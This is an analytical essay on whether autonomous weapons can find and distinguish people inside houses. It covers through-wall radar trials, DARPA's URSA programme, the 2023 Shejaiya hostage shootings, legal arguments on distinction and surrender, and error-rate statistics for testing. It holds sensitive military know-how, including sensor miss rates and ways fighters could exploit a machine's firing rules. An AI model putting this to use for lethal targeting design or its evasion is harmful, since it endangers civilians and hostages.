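In DVIDS's *New Device Will Sense Through Concrete Walls* (2006), Edward Baranoski of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that a handheld "Radar Scope" would detect movements as small as breathing through 12 inches of concrete. He said troops would know within seconds whether anyone was in the next room.

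The results were more modest when Huffman, Hayes and Ericson (2014), in *Through-the-Wall Sensors (TTWS) for Law Enforcement*, tested four devices for the US Justice Department. Three were portable units that an operator holds against the wall, though one of these, the Xaver 400, also works from a distance. The fourth, a prototype called ASTIR, works only from a distance. In one set of trials, a person either walked about or stood still behind a garage wall made of brick, insulation and plasterboard, with two windows.

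| Device and position | Trials | Found when moving | Found when still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xaver 400, against the wall | 31 | 92% | 89% |
| Range-R, against the wall | 30 | 100% | 50% |
| Xaver 100, against the wall | 30 | 83% | 33% |
| Xaver 400, 12 m from the wall | 30 | 33% | 28% |
| ASTIR, 12 m from the wall | 10 | 50% | 17% |
| ASTIR, 30 m from the wall | 10 | 75% | 83% |

The person standing still is the closest match to a hostage or a hiding child. The best device found that person in 89% of trials when an operator held it to the wall, but in only 28% from 12 metres away. Some of these figures come from only a handful of trials. ASTIR did better from 30 metres than from 12, possibly because its signal had a straighter path through the windows at that distance.

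Cinder block was the hardest material to detect people through. The three devices held against it found the person in 87%, 58% and 47% of trials, counting moving and still cases together. ASTIR lost a man walking through a furnished suburban house whenever more than one barrier stood in the way, although it had tracked someone through two thin board walls at a training site. A sensor outside the front wall may therefore be least useful for the back room, where a family is likely to shelter.

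The devices also registered people who were not there. In one test a man walked along the front wall of a room, and his radar shadow made a stronger signal on the back wall than his body made at the front. The operators noted that they would have taken the shadow for a person if they had not known his earlier movements. The Range-R could miss people because it could not detect two at once. If it detected a fighter behind a door, it would not show soldiers a hostage standing beside him.

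Huffman and colleagues acknowledged that their operators always knew somebody was there, which may have inflated the results wherever an operator had to interpret the display. They did not test whether a fan or a small animal would register as a person.

A blank reading is weak evidence that a room is empty. Suppose soldiers think there is a 40% chance that someone is sitting in the back room, and their device detects a still person half the time and never gives a false alarm. After a blank reading, the chance is still 25% (0.2 ÷ 0.8). A second blank reading would lower it by less than the first if a damp wall were blocking the signal both times.

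#### Newer radar

These devices are more than a decade old, and the software that interprets radar signals has improved. Trinh and Shaker (2026), in *Lightweight Range-Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection*, used a low-cost radar intended for care homes, where residents may sit or lie still for hours. Two standard methods averaged between 51% and 79% accuracy on three nearly motionless subjects, while the new method averaged 92% to 95%. *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection* (2026) reports about 92% to 99% in living-room tests. Radar can therefore now detect people who are nearly still in a room, though Trinh and Shaker did not test their method through a wall.

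Counting people is harder than detecting that someone is present. *mmCounter* (Toha, Lu and Nirjon, 2025) used the faint movements of breathing to count groups of people standing still. In a familiar room, the system found 86% of the people, and 88% of those it reported were really there. In an unfamiliar and more difficult room, it found 53%, and about a third of those it reported were not there. People who turn away from the radar give a weaker breathing signal. In a preliminary test, ordinary radar processing missed one of two people standing side by side six inches apart. Soldiers searching a stranger's house are always in an unfamiliar room, and captors may well crowd hostages together.

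Researchers have also tested newer methods through walls. *mmAnomaly* (2026) reports almost no error in locating a hidden person behind most of the barriers tried, but these were styrofoam, particle board and gator board (a stiff foam panel). The system also needed a description of the wall type, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a brick house with unknown partitions. *Human Activity Recognition via Ultra-Wideband Data* (2026) notes that most research on ultra-wideband radar, which the Xaver devices use, takes place in laboratories and covers single actions, and that tiny movements can cause false alarms.

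Designers can reduce the number of people a system misses by accepting more false alarms. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Rule-Based, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning in Human Estimation* (2025) describes a people counter that tries three sensitivity thresholds and keeps the highest count to avoid undercounting. I think this is the right bias for protecting occupants, since a false alarm wastes time but a missed person may die. It is the wrong bias if the rules let the weapon shoot whenever it detects a person.

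### Looking and listening inside

A robot that enters the house does not have to sense through the outside wall. The Defense Innovation Unit says Shield AI's quadcopter sends back 720p video with a delay of under 0.3 seconds, but gives no figure for how often the drone, or a soldier watching its video, finds everyone inside. Even when the drone has mapped every room, the count of people can be wrong, because cameras miss anyone behind furniture, under bedding or in a locked room, and a room that was empty when the drone passed may be occupied a minute later.

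Microphones can pick up people who are out of every camera's view. They fail when captors keep prisoners quiet, when a frightened family hides in silence, or when gunfire drowns out voices. Even a clear recording helps only if someone hears it in time, understands the language and believes the speaker. In Gaza in December 2023, soldiers heard hostages calling from a building but did not believe them.

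### Three hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, shot Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, three Israelis whom Hamas-led attackers had abducted on 7 October. *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), which the Israel Defense Forces published on 28 December, traces the errors back to five days before the shooting.

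On 10 December, soldiers found a note at the exit of a tunnel with "Help" written on it in Hebrew. A Hamas operative's identity card lay beside it, and the soldiers thought it was bait for an ambush. The army's spokesman, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, said in a briefing published by the IDF (2023) that the hostages had been held in a tunnel, and that their captors had probably moved them to a building when Israeli troops advanced.

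The same day, about 600 metres from the tunnel, a reconnaissance battalion of the Golani Brigade was searching buildings for fighters and weapons. It broke into one and sent in a dog to look for explosives. Fighters shot the dog and fired at the soldiers, who fired back. During the battle, commanders heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from inside. Fighters had previously used tricks to draw soldiers into buildings, and army engineers suspected this one contained explosives, so the commanders concluded the cries were a trap. The force withdrew and directed helicopter and tank fire at the building and the area around it.

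The hostages had been in that building. The army believes that the fighters who died there were their captors, and that the three men escaped after the battle. A camera on the dog had recorded their voices but not their faces. *Battalion chief told hostage to approach* (Fabian, 2023) reports that soldiers recovered the camera only on 18 December, when all three men were already dead.

On the morning of 14 December, drone footage showed signs on another building that read "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages". The army suspected another trap because there were blue barrels nearby of a kind that soldiers had found in booby-trapped areas. The building was 200 metres from where the hostages died the next day.

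On 15 December a soldier with a limited view saw three figures, took them for a threat and fired, killing two. The men were shirtless, and one carried a white flag. The third, Haim, fled, and commanders ordered their soldiers to hold fire so that they could identify him. About fifteen minutes later the battalion commander heard someone shout "help" and "they are shooting at me" in Hebrew. He repeated the order and called out in Hebrew, "come toward us". Haim came out of a building towards the soldiers. Two of them had not heard the order over the noise of a nearby tank, and they shot him dead.

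#### Four different failures

The army lacked intelligence about the two buildings, though it knew there were hostages in Shejaiya and had acted to prevent strikes on places where it suspected they were. Captors work hard to hide where they hold hostages, so I find this failure the hardest to blame on anyone.

From 10 December onwards the army had evidence but misread it. The note, the cries and the signs appeared within five days, and each time the army dismissed them as a deception. One enemy unit could have staged all three, so they were not independent proof, but they did justify asking whether somebody was really calling for help. The soldiers had some reason to fear a trap. That was a reason to stay out of the building, but it did not show that no hostages were inside, since captors may well put explosives in the house where they hold their prisoners. The commanders also had an alternative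 to sending their own men in or ignoring the voices, because the IDF had special forces ready in every combat zone in case a unit identified a building with hostages.

Commanders had also not told front-line soldiers that hostages were probably in the district, or what to do if they met any, according to Ynetnews. Somebody at the division reviewed photographs of the signs and dismissed them. The military concluded that its forces had not been sufficiently aware that they might meet hostages while clearing buildings in ordinary combat. It had prepared to encounter hostages mainly in special rescue operations.

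The shooting itself would also have been wrong even if nobody had known of any hostages. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the three were not moving threateningly and held up a white flag, so it would have been right to confirm who they were before firing. He stressed the need to follow standard operating procedures (the wording in the IDF's English text, which Fabian translates as "open-fire regulations"). He did not say outright that the soldiers had broken those rules. He found no malice and said they had acted correctly as they understood the situation.

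Ynetnews reports that the army had marked the area "red" and closed it to Gazan civilians, so the soldiers immediately suspected anyone they saw there. The first shooter had seen the white flag but said that nobody was waving it. The soldiers' orders may not have amounted to a shoot-on-detection rule, but their assumption about anyone found in the area was much like the one behind such a rule.

A machine built only to recognise human shapes might have missed the hostages on 10 December, when the dog's camera recorded their voices but not their images. It would probably have detected all three five days later, when they were standing in the open, and would have fired on them under a rule that treated everyone in the red area as hostile.

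### Warnings, call-outs and pauses

All these methods try to find people from the outside, but a force can also give occupants a chance to reveal themselves. Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". This exception can cover an attack that depends on surprise. In building clearing, a force can warn a whole neighbourhood that fighting is coming or call on the people in one house to come out.

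Ynetnews reports that Halevi thought the soldiers at Shejaiya should have waited another second and shouted a question in Hebrew, since the hostages would have answered in Hebrew. This would have delayed them very little. It would also have been possible on 10 December, at least in a lull in the firing, but the published findings include no mention of an attempt to reply to the voices. An answer could still have been a trick, although a conversation is harder to fake than a single word.

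The battalion commander's call on 15 December brought Haim out, but he died because two of the soldiers did not know about it. Calling people out puts them in more danger than leaving them where they are, unless everyone who could shoot knows that they are coming. An armed machine creates the same danger if it remains free to fire at any figure in the doorway when a person calls the occupants out. Getting an order to hold fire to the machine in time is a problem of communications and human control.

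Occupants also need a safe way out. An exit is useless if it leads into an area where soldiers suspect everyone they see, as the case of the three hostages shows. People still held captive and the very ill cannot use an exit at all. The call itself may fail if people are deaf, don't understand the language or think it is a trick, just as the soldiers thought the cries were a trick.

For these reasons, a reply is much better evidence than silence. An answer from the back room shows that at least one person is there, but silence may mean that the house is empty or that a captor is keeping someone quiet. A commander who treats silence as proof that only fighters remain makes the same mistake as the analysts who counted four men in the Shawal Valley.

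#### What these measures cost

Soldiers who give a warning lose the advantage of surprise. Fighters who know soldiers are about to enter can choose their positions, lay explosives or escape. They can also kill their hostages, move them, or push them to the windows. When a rescue team knows where a hostage is and that his captors intend to kill him, a warning may put him in more danger than entering unannounced would.

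The argument for surprise is weaker in an ordinary search. In the example of the two-storey house, the fighters upstairs have already been shooting at the soldiers and know they are outside. The soldiers don't know that there is a hostage, so they have no rescue plan that surprise could help. Waiting is still risky even when a machine goes first, since the fighters may use the time to attack and a wounded person inside may bleed to death. But if the soldiers have cover, they can often take a few more minutes to listen. On 15 December a quarter of an hour was enough for the battalion commander to hear Hebrew.

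Sharing information about hostages also carries risks. The more units know where the army suspects a hostage is, the greater the risk that his captors learn of it and move him, or work out who informed on them. Fighters who know that soldiers will stop for a cry of "hostages" also have more reason to fake one. Commanders can limit the first risk by warning soldiers about hostages without giving the address or the source. Soldiers at Shejaiya needed to know that hostages could be in any house, that they might escape and approach, and whom to tell about a sign or a voice, but not how the army had learned about the captives.

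Halevi ordered commanders to give their forces the hostages' photographs and possible locations, and to improve reporting in both directions. According to Hagari, every soldier in the Gaza area received the lessons of the investigation. An autonomous weapon would need the same update before clearing its next house. Passing the information to its operators would protect nobody unless they could change the weapon's firing rules to account for an unarmed person coming out of a doorway.

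## Telling fighters from civilians, hostages and people who surrender

Suppose the machine in the two-storey house has found the person behind the half-open door. It can measure his body heat, height and posture, and perhaps detect a long object in one hand. Software turns those measurements into labels such as "adult", "standing" or "rifle", usually with a confidence score. To decide whether they may attack him, the soldiers need a different kind of information: his status (whether he belongs to an enemy force), his conduct (whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting) and sometimes his intent (whether he is about to shoot or give up).

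Soldiers infer from what they see and hear whether someone is a fighter, a civilian, a hostage or a person surrendering, and software would have to do the same. When two regular armies fight in a trench, a uniform and a rifle are good evidence that someone is an enemy combatant. But the ICRC gives an example in which a lawful target and a protected civilian could look exactly the same on video. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war remains protected if he does it for personal gain. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers may attack him for as long as that lasts.

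### Four people a machine could misjudge

The people in this table are invented, but none of them would be out of place in a house where fighters have taken shelter.

| Person | What sensors might register | Legal position | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident who keeps a shotgun against burglars | Adult holding a gun | Civilian, protected unless he takes a direct part in the fighting | Why he has the gun and what he does with it |
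| Hostage in his captors' clothes, forced to hold an empty rifle | Armed adult standing among fighters | Protected | He is a captive acting under threat |
| Fighter with a stomach wound, rifle beside him | Adult lying within reach of a weapon | Protected if he can't defend himself and commits no hostile act | Whether he can still fight |
| Child behind a sofa | Some hair, or a patch of warmth | Civilian | Age, which the sofa hides |

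Better object recognition would not save the resident or the hostage. In the earlier example of a house with two fighters and eight civilians, suppose that both fighters carry rifles, one resident has a shotgun, and the hostage is holding the empty rifle. A detector that finds every gun and never mistakes anything else for one would flag all four people, even though two of them are protected civilians.

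The resident may also look hostile. If a machine breaks through his door at night, he might well point the shotgun at it, thinking he is being robbed. Soldiers who came through that door could normally fire at him under their rules of engagement, since they would reasonably expect him to shoot them. Unless soldiers are right behind the machine, he threatens only equipment, so pointing the gun is a much weaker reason to kill him.

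Even a medic kneeling beside a wounded fighter might be unsure whether he is losing consciousness or waiting with a grenade under his body. A thermal camera shows a warm figure on the floor in both cases, and a sleeping resident would look much the same.

The child is hard to identify mostly because of occlusion. Software can often tell children from adults by height and proportions, but the sofa blocks the view of both. A program that sorts everyone into "fighter" or "civilian" will still assign one of those labels when only a patch of hair is visible. Its designers can add a third label for cases where the evidence is too weak to decide. Because the law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, the weapon would then have to treat everyone with that label as a civilian.

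### DARPA's attempt to read intent

DARPA tried to infer intent more directly. According to DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, the programme of that name (URSA) set out to develop autonomous systems that would detect hostile forces in cities and positively identify them before any US troops made contact with them. Its new element was the use of stimuli. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) explains that URSA would measure how people responded to natural or created stimuli and use the responses to help deduce their intentions. The four companies that worked on the first phase were Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology, according to Williams's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019).

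Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, described the idea in the Defense One interview *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* A van drives towards a checkpoint at 55 miles per hour, and the soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or full of children. They can't tell from outside, so they put up a stop sign, then send up a flare or fire warning shots if their rules allow it. The driver's reaction to each step gives them information.

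URSA was meant to tell fighters from civilians on ordinary streets. Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* describes a drone that flies up to an unknown person, gives a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and records the response. It may repeat this several times. It then sends the responses, video and location data to a human who judges the risk. DARPA says humans make the final decision on whether to escalate. Root wanted to use autonomy while suspicion was low and involve a human more closely as it rose.

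DARPA began consulting ethicists before it signed contracts with the companies, and a panel of lawyers, philosophers and other academics met every three months to give written guidance. One adviser, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was less comfortable with automation that makes judgements than with automation that presents facts to people. He thought machines were not very good at judging whether a person is a combatant.

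Root acknowledged the weaknesses. People may ignore a drone because they are deaf or the street is noisy, and some have a good reason to be outside. Someone having a bad day might throw a rock at it. He noted that suspects who get angry under interrogation are often innocent, and he worried that the drones might terrorise the population. "I'm not convinced that it's going to work", he said, but he was convinced that someone should try.

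Repeating the message helps only with people who could have obeyed it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 90% of civilians are able to respond and that each of them has a 20% chance of ignoring any one message. After three messages, fewer than 1% of that group have ignored all three. The other 10% can never comply because they are tied up, bedridden, deaf or too young to understand. About 11% of all civilians therefore look uncooperative after three messages, and a hundred more messages would not bring the figure below 10%. The share of people who can't respond may be much higher indoors than on a street, because captors keep hostages in houses and families care for the sick there. A fighter can also pass the test by obeying the message.

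Root expected testing to begin in fiscal year 2021. In April 2023 DARPA demonstrated URSA to senior US military police officers. Colonel Jonathan Bennett, one of the officers, wrote afterwards that they were "highly impressed" and were discussing further tests in training exercises, but he gave no figures. DARPA does not appear to have published error rates for the programme, so outsiders cannot tell how often URSA mistook a frightened civilian for a threat or a calm fighter for a civilian.

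### Whether a target profile can keep up with a person

URSA left the final judgement to a human, whereas an autonomous weapon has to rely on its target profile. The ICRC argues that such a profile cannot account for changes in a person's legal status.

The argument is that the user's last chance to judge whether an attack is lawful comes when he activates the weapon. He must therefore satisfy himself beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout its area and for as long as it is active, allowing for changes he could reasonably foresee. In the ICRC's view, he can do this only for targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike. A warship is very likely to remain a military objective for the next hour, whereas a fighter may become a protected person within seconds.

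The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also raises the prohibition on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that sent in large numbers of machines unable to recognise surrender or unconsciousness might violate that rule, depending on how it used them.

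In the two-storey house, the weapon may fire only a few minutes after activation, but in that time the fighter upstairs may have lost consciousness, and the hostage may have picked up the fallen rifle to throw it out of the window.

The ICRC's argument is partly legal and partly about engineering. Its engineering claim is that a general pattern of shape, heat and movement cannot capture everything that might protect someone from attack. How far this is true depends on the machine. Unlike a landmine, a machine that checks again just before firing could detect that a man has dropped his rifle. The ICRC also points to the infinite variety of human movement and behaviour, but soldiers face the same variety and make mistakes too, so variety alone does not show that machines must do worse.

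The legal claim is that a human must make the judgement. If that is correct, better sensors cannot solve the problem, because a machine's last-second check is still not a human decision. A manufacturer could therefore use good test results to refute the engineering claim, but not the legal one.

### Recognising surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) asks whether an army could ethically use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender. He argues that the answer depends largely on time. If targets have only a brief opportunity to surrender between launch and impact, the weapon's inability to recognise surrender does not rule out its use. This fits ordinary practice, since armies already use artillery shells, which cannot recognise surrender in flight. But Sparrow expects highly autonomous weapons, and those that stay active for a long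 time before striking, to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

Unlike an artillery shell, a machine that spends twenty minutes going from room to room gives a fighter in the last bedroom time to hear it coming, think about his position and try several ways of surrendering. By Sparrow's reasoning, the machine should be able to recognise those attempts.

Some ways of surrendering are hard to recognise. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down his weapon and one about to shoulder it may look similar to a system that works from sensor readings. States also interpret some signals differently. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

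Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that recognising surrender is easier than critics suggest. Wood notes that Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and that the other side has no duty to guess at hidden intentions. On this reading, a machine only needs to recognise accepted signals, such as laying down arms and raising both hands. Wood says that machines can do this reliably and that some existing platforms already include the function.

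A machine may be unable to perceive a clear signal of surrender, even though Wood is right that the law does not require mind-reading. Wood's list of accepted signals includes saying that one surrenders. If a man shouts through a closed door that he is coming out unarmed, a soldier in the corridor should understand him, but a machine that checks only for two raised hands might shoot him when he appears with one arm up and the other broken. As Wood stresses, the Protocol protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, whatever the attacker believed. A hostage was never fighting, so he may not think of making a gesture of surrender, and he may not be free to make one.

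Wood argues that an attacker's duty to wounded fighters depends on what information the attacker can reasonably obtain. A pilot strafing a position can hardly tell who has stopped fighting, whereas soldiers clearing a trench can look at the wounded and hear them scream, so the soldiers' legal duty is stricter. He says a weapon's distance and sensors will likewise limit what it can recognise, and therefore where commanders may use it. A machine in a bedroom is a couple of metres from the wounded man, so on Wood's reasoning its users should have to meet a standard close to the soldiers'.

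Protected people might instead carry a signal made for machines. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) explores a version of the red cross symbol that sensors could read on several frequencies, with encryption and authentication as possible safeguards against misuse. This could work for medics and ambulances, because an authority can issue the emblem to them in advance. It would do little for people in the house, because no authority issues emblems to people in case they are taken hostage, and captors could take an emblem away or wear it themselves.

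### Does the law judge the weapon or the attack?

Wood's reply on surrender is part of a wider defence of autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt, then a law professor at the US Naval War College, made a similar case more than a decade earlier in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He was responding to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on the grounds that such weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt objected that the group had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all might still be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert where there are no civilians.

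Schmitt, who argued against a ban on autonomous weapons, takes a much stricter position on towns. He says an autonomous weapon intended for use against people in urban areas, where civilians and fighters regularly mix, must be able to distinguish between them. Otherwise, he considers it indiscriminate in itself, and therefore unlawful before anyone has fired it. He adds that a system must treat a person as a civilian if it cannot satisfactorily identify them as a lawful target. A machine built to shoot anyone it detects in occupied houses would fail both requirements.

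Schmitt also suggests that a machine could handle doubt by assigning values to sensor data and calculating how likely it is that someone is a lawful target. Signs that the person is a child would lower the figure a good deal, and signs of a weapon would raise it. Human operators would set the level of doubt at which the machine must hold fire, accepting more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in quieter places. He concedes that this threshold is hard to set, because the legal test is whether a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would hesitate.

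Such a score would probably protect a child standing in the open. It would protect the child behind the sofa less well, because the machine can't measure that child's size. It would work against the armed resident and the hostage, because the feature that raises their scores is unrelated to their status. Schmitt also says that a reasonable attacker may consider the safety of his own force, which supports a stricter threshold when only a machine is at risk.

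#### The command centre and the house

Wood argues that the duty of distinction applies to the people who carry out an attack, not to their equipment. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among its staff, and assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send a small armed drone that recognises combat dress reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would probably kill three to five of the civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful and that choosing the bomb would be illegal, since an attacker must minimise harm to civilians.

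If the attacker can only choose between that bomb and that drone, it is hard to deny that the drone is better, since it kills four civilians and the bomb kills ten people. But the soldiers outside the two-storey house can also wait, call the people out, or send in a robot that fires only after a person has approved the shot. Wood's comparison also assumes that the bomb would be lawful. Bombing a house that contains two fighters and eight civilians might well be disproportionate, and in that case killing fewer people than the bomb would not show that using the drone was lawful.

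The deeper disagreement between Wood and the ICRC is over what counts as the attack. For Wood, the commander attacks the building, and the janitor whom the drone shoots is an incidental casualty even though the drone aimed at him. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a particular person as an attack and says that attack begins when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that views differ on this.

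The choice determines what has to be verified. If the house is the target, the soldiers have to verify once, at the front door, that it is a military objective, but if each person is a target, a person or a machine has to verify each one. The ICRC's reading seems better suited to a machine that goes through a house choosing people one at a time. On Wood's reading, a family the machine mistook for fighters would enter the legal assessment only as expected collateral damage, and soldiers who did not know the family was there would not have expected any.

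Where fighters wear no uniforms, Wood writes, distinction often requires holding fire until someone commits a violent act or otherwise takes a direct part in the fighting. He acknowledges that civilians in such wars may regularly need to carry guns. A machine should therefore check whether a person is armed and whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a target, for example by aiming it at soldiers or civilians. This would protect the resident as long as his shotgun pointed at the floor, and probably the hostage too, unless his captors made him aim. It would also spare a lookout who was directing mortar fire by mobile phone. Wood accepts that a cautious system would miss such people, because it would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence otherwise.

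So neither Schmitt nor Wood supports a machine that fires at everyone it detects in a house whose occupants are unknown. They disagree with the ICRC about machines that discriminate well, and testers would have to measure how well any given machine does that.

### What tests have measured

Neither Schmitt nor Wood cites measured error rates from inside a building. Schmitt could hardly have had any in 2013, when he wrote that no such weapons had gone beyond the design stage. Wood's figure of three to five civilian deaths comes from a thought experiment.

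The US Army has tested robots on the easier task of finding people. *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report* (Childers, Millemaci and colleagues, 2022) describes a July 2022 trial in which three companies' ground robots looked for people around a mock town in Maryland. The five scenarios in the town included a pedestrian stepping out of a building's shadow and two people standing and moving behind windows on different floors. The companies' technicians knew in advance what would happen and could point and zoom the sensors accordingly. The Army's researchers concluded that the robots were usable for limited surveillance and reconnaissance tasks.

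None of the five scenarios required a robot to tell a fighter from a civilian. In one run planned for a second set, on a wooded trail, a person would carry an object along the trail, put it down and walk on, which is roughly what a surrendering fighter does with a rifle. The team did not carry out that run. It chose its runs partly based on what the companies said their systems could do.

Very few public error rates seem to exist for recognising a weapon or a surrender in a dark, dusty, furnished room, and an army that had them would have reasons to keep them secret. Error rates measured on clear daylight images would be a poor substitute, because dust hides edges, a door frame can hide a raised hand, and a rifle seen from the front is little more than a small dark circle.

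#### Comparison with people

Schmitt argues that human judgment is imperfect too. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that was climbing normally. The ship's computers correctly showed the climb, but the sailors believed the aircraft was diving to attack. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, misidentified them as Iraqi, and shot them down. At Shejaiya, soldiers shot three hostages although one carried a white flag.

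These cases show that human control does not guarantee a correct decision, and Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* accordingly compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers instead of with an ideal. But the Vincennes computers correctly measured altitude, a physical quantity that instruments measure well. They did not determine that the aircraft was full of civilians. The difficult question in the house is more like recognizing those civilians than measuring altitude.

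Famous mistakes don't yield an error rate, because nobody counts the times a sailor or soldier correctly held fire. Psychologists do count them in shoot/don't-shoot experiments, where volunteers or police officers react to images of armed and unarmed people. A commander still couldn't use a percentage from such an experiment to decide whether to prefer a machine, because the participants know that nobody will shoot back, and they usually have to answer very fast, whereas a machine might be able to wait.

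A fair comparison would put soldiers and machines through the same rooms, with the same actors, and count how often each fires at a protected person and how often each fails to identify a fighter. Both counts are necessary because reducing one error can increase the other. A machine that never fires, for example, would never shoot a civilian, however poorly it identified fighters. The soldiers should be allowed to use the methods available to them, such as shouting a question. If the machine would replace a remote operator, the comparison should include that operator too.

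### How many trials an error rate needs

If a manufacturer tests its machine on civilians and it never flags one as a fighter, the true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 error-free trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a tester who sees 300 of them can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To support "below 0.1%", the tester needs about 3,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the error rate to be ruled out.

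A single error raises the requirement by more than half.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| False positives below 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| False positives below 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| False positives below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

In the house with eight civilians, the machine detects 7.2 of them on average. Even at a rate of 1%, it would fire at about seven civilians in every hundred such houses.

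All these trials measure how the machine treats civilians. The tester needs a separate series with people playing fighters to find out how many it misses, and another with people who surrender. The results also hold only for conditions like those in the test. To support "below 1%" separately for each of the 48 combinations of three light levels, four amounts of concealment and four postures, the tester needs about 14,400 trials without an error. He could run fewer by assuming that results carry over from one combination to another, but then the claimed error rate for a child hiding in a dark corner, for example, depends on that assumption.

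It is just as easy to misjudge whether trials are independent. Three hundred frames from a video of one man crouching are closer to one trial than to 300, because the software will probably get the next frame right if it got the last one right. Suppose a tester films 30 actors ten times each, and results for the same actor have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 300 trials are equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent ones. If the software makes no errors in any of them, the test supports a claim that its error rate is below roughly 5%.

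A software update can also change the error rate, so results from the old version may not apply to the new one. Fighters will also change the conditions on purpose. If they learn that the machine doesn't shoot people with raised hands, one of them can raise his hands until it turns away. If they learn that it identifies fighters by their rifles, they can hide theirs and give one to a hostage. Three thousand error-free trials with cooperative actors don't establish an upper limit on the error rate against people who are trying to cause errors.

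## Rules of engagement that make the machine wait

A force that does not know how often its machine mistakes civilians for fighters can still decide what conditions must be met before the machine fires. Rules of engagement set such conditions for soldiers. The U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1*, a dictionary of military terms, defines them as governing when US forces "initiate and/or continue" combat. They therefore also cover when to stop, which matters inside a house because a fighter may drop his rifle after the first shot.

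A commander outside the two-storey house could give the machine any of five rules, listed here from the most permissive to the strictest.

| Rule for the machine | Whom it could still shoot |
|---|---|
| Fire at anyone not known to be friendly | Everyone it detects except the force's own side |
| Fire only at people positively identified as hostile | The fighters, and anyone it misidentifies, such as a hostage whose captors make him hold a rifle |
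| Fire only in response to a hostile act | Anyone who attacks, including a resident who fires his shotgun at whatever broke down his door |
| Fire only on a specific human order | Anyone whom the person giving the order misjudges |
| Carry no lethal weapon | Nobody |

"Friendly" here means the force's own or allied troops. The most permissive rule therefore allows the weapon to shoot anyone else it detects, including a baby in the back room.

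This ranking is only approximate. Requiring a hostile act protects a sleeping fighter soldiers could otherwise attack, but it endangers the frightened resident, who might have been spared by careful identification. Requiring a human order protects the people inside only if the person giving it knows something about them. An unarmed machine can't shoot anyone, but soldiers may still fire because of what it shows them, and it can't stop a fighter who is about to kill the hostage.

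### Weapons free, tight and hold

Armies already have short commands for several of these rules. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), a manual for infantry platoons, lists three weapons control statuses:

- **Weapons free:** soldiers may engage targets that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** they may engage only targets that they have positively identified as enemy.
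- **Weapons hold:** they may fire only if someone engages them or orders them to fire.

The statuses are mainly meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Under the manual, platoon leaders should choose a stricter status as that risk rises. A leader who knows no friendly troops are nearby may be able to set "weapons free", which lets his soldiers fire at long range, where targets are hard to tell apart. If he considered only the risk to friendly troops, he could also set it for a house where a family lives.

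The manual leaves the protection of civilians to the rules of engagement, which define who is a noncombatant and how soldiers must treat noncombatants. In one example, higher command restricts anti-armour weapons to prevent civilian casualties, so a subordinate commander sets "weapons tight" for those weapons. A control status can protect civilians this way only if the commander considers them when setting it.

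Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, wants to extend the statuses to autonomous weapons. In a 2026 column for Blaze Media, he argues that a machine's inability to judge context matters only where civilians and fighters are hard to tell apart. He would allow "weapons free" or "weapons tight" in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, with large warships and little civilian traffic, but require "weapons hold" in a dense city such as Tehran. He wants the military to write this into doctrine and reserve the most permissive statuses for places where targets are easy to tell apart.

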